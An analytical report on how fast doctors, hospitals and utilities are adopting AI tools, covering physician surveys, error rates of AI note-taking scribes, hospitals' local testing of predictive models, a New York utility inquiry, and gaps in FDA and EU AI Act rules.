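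A doctor may also forget to mention something important. Peter Bonis is chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference software. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary tract infection and deliberately left out that the patient was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. A tool connected to the patient's record might have found the pregnancy there.

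### What larger surveys show

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives much better figures, from 1,692 US doctors surveyed in January and February 2026. According to its summary, over 80% use AI professionally, but this includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In total, 72% used at least one AI tool in their work, up from 48% in 2024.

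Only 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis, up from the 12% in 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. But 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share. A doctor who asks for the standard treatment for a condition may act on the answer, so a wrong summary can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. Between 39% and 56% of doctors used AI for at least one of these purposes, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The survey does not separate chatbots doctors chose from tools their employers supplied.

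Doximity, an online network for doctors, found a similar rise among its members, from 47% using AI in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. Its members may not be typical of all doctors. Only 8% said that their institution had a clear process for decisions about AI and that they understood its policies.

British general practitioners were further behind in January 2025. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports that 25% of 1,005 respondents used generative AI, which produces text or images, in their clinical work. About a quarter of those users, or roughly 7% of all respondents, asked it to suggest diagnoses. Most of these doctors had employers that neither encouraged nor prohibited such tools, with 85% reporting no encouragement and only 3% reporting a ban. 95% had no professional training in using them.

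Some clinicians use tools that their hospital has not authorised. In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey of 518 healthcare providers and administrators (Paone, 2026), 40% had come across such a tool in their organisation. EMARKETER reports that 17% admitted using unauthorised tools themselves, and about one in ten had done so for direct patient care. The true figures could be lower, because Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in emphasising the dangers of unapproved tools, or higher, because people may be reluctant to admit breaking rules.

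Network records avoid the problem of self-reporting. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined civil servants' visits to generative AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only one the government had approved, accounted for 6% of use, and other popular sites accounted for the rest. These were office workers rather than clinicians, but the records show that supplying an approved chatbot does not ensure that staff use it.

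### Note-taking tools spread quickly through hospitals

Hospitals themselves introduced one of the fastest-spreading tools, the "ambient scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals. Less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 73% of them used scribes and 77% used some form of generative AI.

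The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the electronic health record rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% a year later. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, had found that another 24.7% of hospitals planned to adopt such models within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. Hospitals therefore moved only slightly faster than they had planned, though a near doubling in a year is still fast for this sector. Richwine and colleagues say that use more than doubled and far exceeded projections, but they compare the 77%, which is a broader measure, with the 2024 figure for built-in models only.

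A hospital can move quickly and still run a useful pilot. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe one at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They assessed 356 of the drafts, with these results:

| Problem in the draft | Share of assessed notes |
|---|---|
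| Left out information the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented information that nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| At least one error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly said that the patient had diabetes. At the rate in the last row, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error.

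Doctors were supposed to correct the drafts before signing them. Among 960 notes with editing records, they left 14.9% unchanged. If serious errors were as common in unchanged notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records with a serious error that no one had edited. The true number could be lower, because doctors have less reason to edit a good draft, or higher, because they may edit a draft without noticing its worst mistake. The participants were volunteers who judged their own notes, which may also have affected the results.

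Recording an assessment took a median of 38 seconds, so this kind of check is practical for a hospital. It showed which errors were common and how many notes went unedited, which a doctor couldn't learn from reading one note at a time.

Other tests have found similar errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that every one left out information. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors considered a scribe safe as long as they checked each note before submitting it.

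Ontario tested AI scribes before approving vendors whose products doctors could buy, but the faults it found made little difference to which products passed. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated consultations and that all 20 approved vendors had some problem with accuracy. Nine of the 20 systems made up information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario also found that five of the approved vendors had not submitted the required assessments of security threats and privacy.

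Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), replied that the audit concerned tools from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The first point is fair, because newer scribes may make fewer errors, and two consultations are too few to measure how often any product fails. The assumption of clinician review is less reassuring, because about one note in seven at Davis went unedited even though doctors knew they were taking part in a safety pilot.

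### Hospitals that buy tools without testing them

A hospital can take years to buy an AI tool without testing it on its own patients. A 2025 paper by Paige Nong and colleagues examined how many hospitals do such testing, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% tested them for bias.

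ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after it went into use. These figures look better, but a hospital could count towards the evaluation totals by evaluating only a few of its models.

Everson and colleagues applied a stricter measure to the 2024 results, counting a hospital as making a check only if it did so for most or all of its predictive models. On that measure, 66% tested for accuracy, 53% tested for bias and 53% monitored models after launch. About a third of hospitals using predictive models did none of these things for most of their models. Since roughly 76% of hospitals used such models, about a quarter of all US hospitals relied mainly on models they had neither tested locally nor monitored.

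The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons, suggested by Nong's team, that some hospitals skip these tests, including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that the tests aren't required. Local testing was more common in hospitals with high profit margins and in those in larger systems. A small rural hospital may therefore be the slowest to buy a model and still the least able to test it.

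Slow adoption of AI is weak evidence that a hospital tests its tools. In 2024, 40% of the hospitals that made all three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI, and another 40% planned to do so within a year. Only 28% of the hospitals that made none of the checks were using it, compared with 61% of those that made just one. Even a local test can fail to show that a model predicts the wrong target, as happened when University of Colorado Health tested Epic's sepsis model.

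Hospitals are now slow to adopt only some AI tools, and buying a tool through official channels doesn't by itself make adoption slow. Hospitals bought AI scribes and spread them within a few years, while doctors adopted chatbots without waiting for hospitals to buy them. Adoption is still slow for tools such as Epic's second sepsis model, which hospitals have to connect to live records and fit into nurses' work. Many hospitals wait to adopt these tools without testing them in the meantime.

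### Utilities and the New York inquiry

Nobody has published comparable surveys of chatbot use by grid operators and utility engineers, so their pace of adoption is harder to judge. New York's regulator, the Public Service Commission, has started to collect some of the missing information. On 17 September 2026 it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies for managing AI.

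The order opened an inquiry, though Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit and quotes a warning of "growing dependency" in its headline. The risks listed in the order, which include invented answers, faulty settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", are concerns rather than findings. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common standards for managing AI.

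Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That would include the neural networks that utilities have used in load forecasting since the 1990s. A long inventory would therefore not by itself show that general-purpose models had reached control rooms. An inventory could also be incomplete, because some staff may be using chatbots without the utility's knowledge.

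In the New York examples that Utility Dive describes, utilities mostly use AI outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for customer service and inspections. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data so that crews can manage vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up capacity for large new customers.

Bryce Yonker, head of Grid Forward, gives a similar picture of the wider industry in an opinion piece for Latitude Media. Nearly 500 people from utilities, data centres and AI companies attended the GridFWD conference in 2025. Yonker had expected dramatic change but found "incremental steps". General-purpose assistants such as Copilot and Gemini were showing promise in back offices, while work on control rooms was only beginning. He adds that no existing standards for controlling AI fit the way grid operators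 work.

*Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning that could improve planning for new grid connections. This work need not involve a general-purpose model, so it is weak evidence that chatbots are entering grid operations.

Control rooms still seem slow to adopt AI. California's outage assistant is one of the few language-model tools known to be in use close to operations. The offices that prepare operators' work may not be as slow. An engineer could ask a chatbot to draft a maintenance procedure, and an operator might follow it months later without knowing where a mistake came from. Yonker warns that a wrong assumption about critical equipment in a regulatory filing could be catastrophic. Utilities would need to track AI-written documents as well as AI software to catch such errors.

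### Rules that enforce or loosen the stages

Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules to slow adoption, but those rules leave out much of the AI that doctors and utility staff now use, and some do not yet apply.

| Rule | What it covers | Status | Main tools outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Software intended for diagnosis or treatment, unless an exemption applies | In force, with looser guidance since January 2026 | Decision support that doctors can check, most scribes, general chatbots |
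| US health-record transparency rule | Predictive tools that developers supply with certified record software | Health department proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 | Tools that hospitals buy separately or build, doctors' own chatbots |
| EU AI Act, electricity | AI used as a safety component in electricity supply | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Most office tools and probably many forecasts |
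| EU AI Act, medical devices | AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Most scribes, general chatbots, the lowest-risk devices |

US law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional check the basis for its recommendation. Previously, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options usually counted as a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

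That exemption relies on doctors noticing when a recommendation is wrong, which they often failed to do in the experiments with planted errors. The exemption is safer for a recommendation that a doctor can check against a published guideline than for one that depends on a pattern in thousands of records.

An alarm for an emergency such as sepsis still generally counts as a medical device, because staff have little time to check its reasoning. Even so, Epic's sepsis model spread widely years before the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's tool. The FDA regulates software according to the use its developer intends, so a chatbot sold for general purposes does not normally become a medical device when a doctor asks it about a patient.

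The US transparency rule requires disclosure but not testing. The Association of Health Care Journalists explains that the health department's 2024 rule made developers of certified record software give users information to help them evaluate AI tools. This information might have led buyers of Epic's first sepsis model to question its training target. The department has proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital would be wise to ask for the same information in its contract.

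The EU's duties for high-risk AI go further, requiring developers to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. European medical-device law already requires evidence of safety, so the delay does not leave medical AI unregulated. The delay matters more for electricity, where there is less regulation specific to AI. The high-risk category for electricity is also narrow, because it covers only safety components. A system that protects equipment from dangerous overloads would probably qualify, but a chatbot that drafts outage reports probably would not.

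Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before then, and a hospital or utility that buys an exempt system may have to run the missing tests itself.
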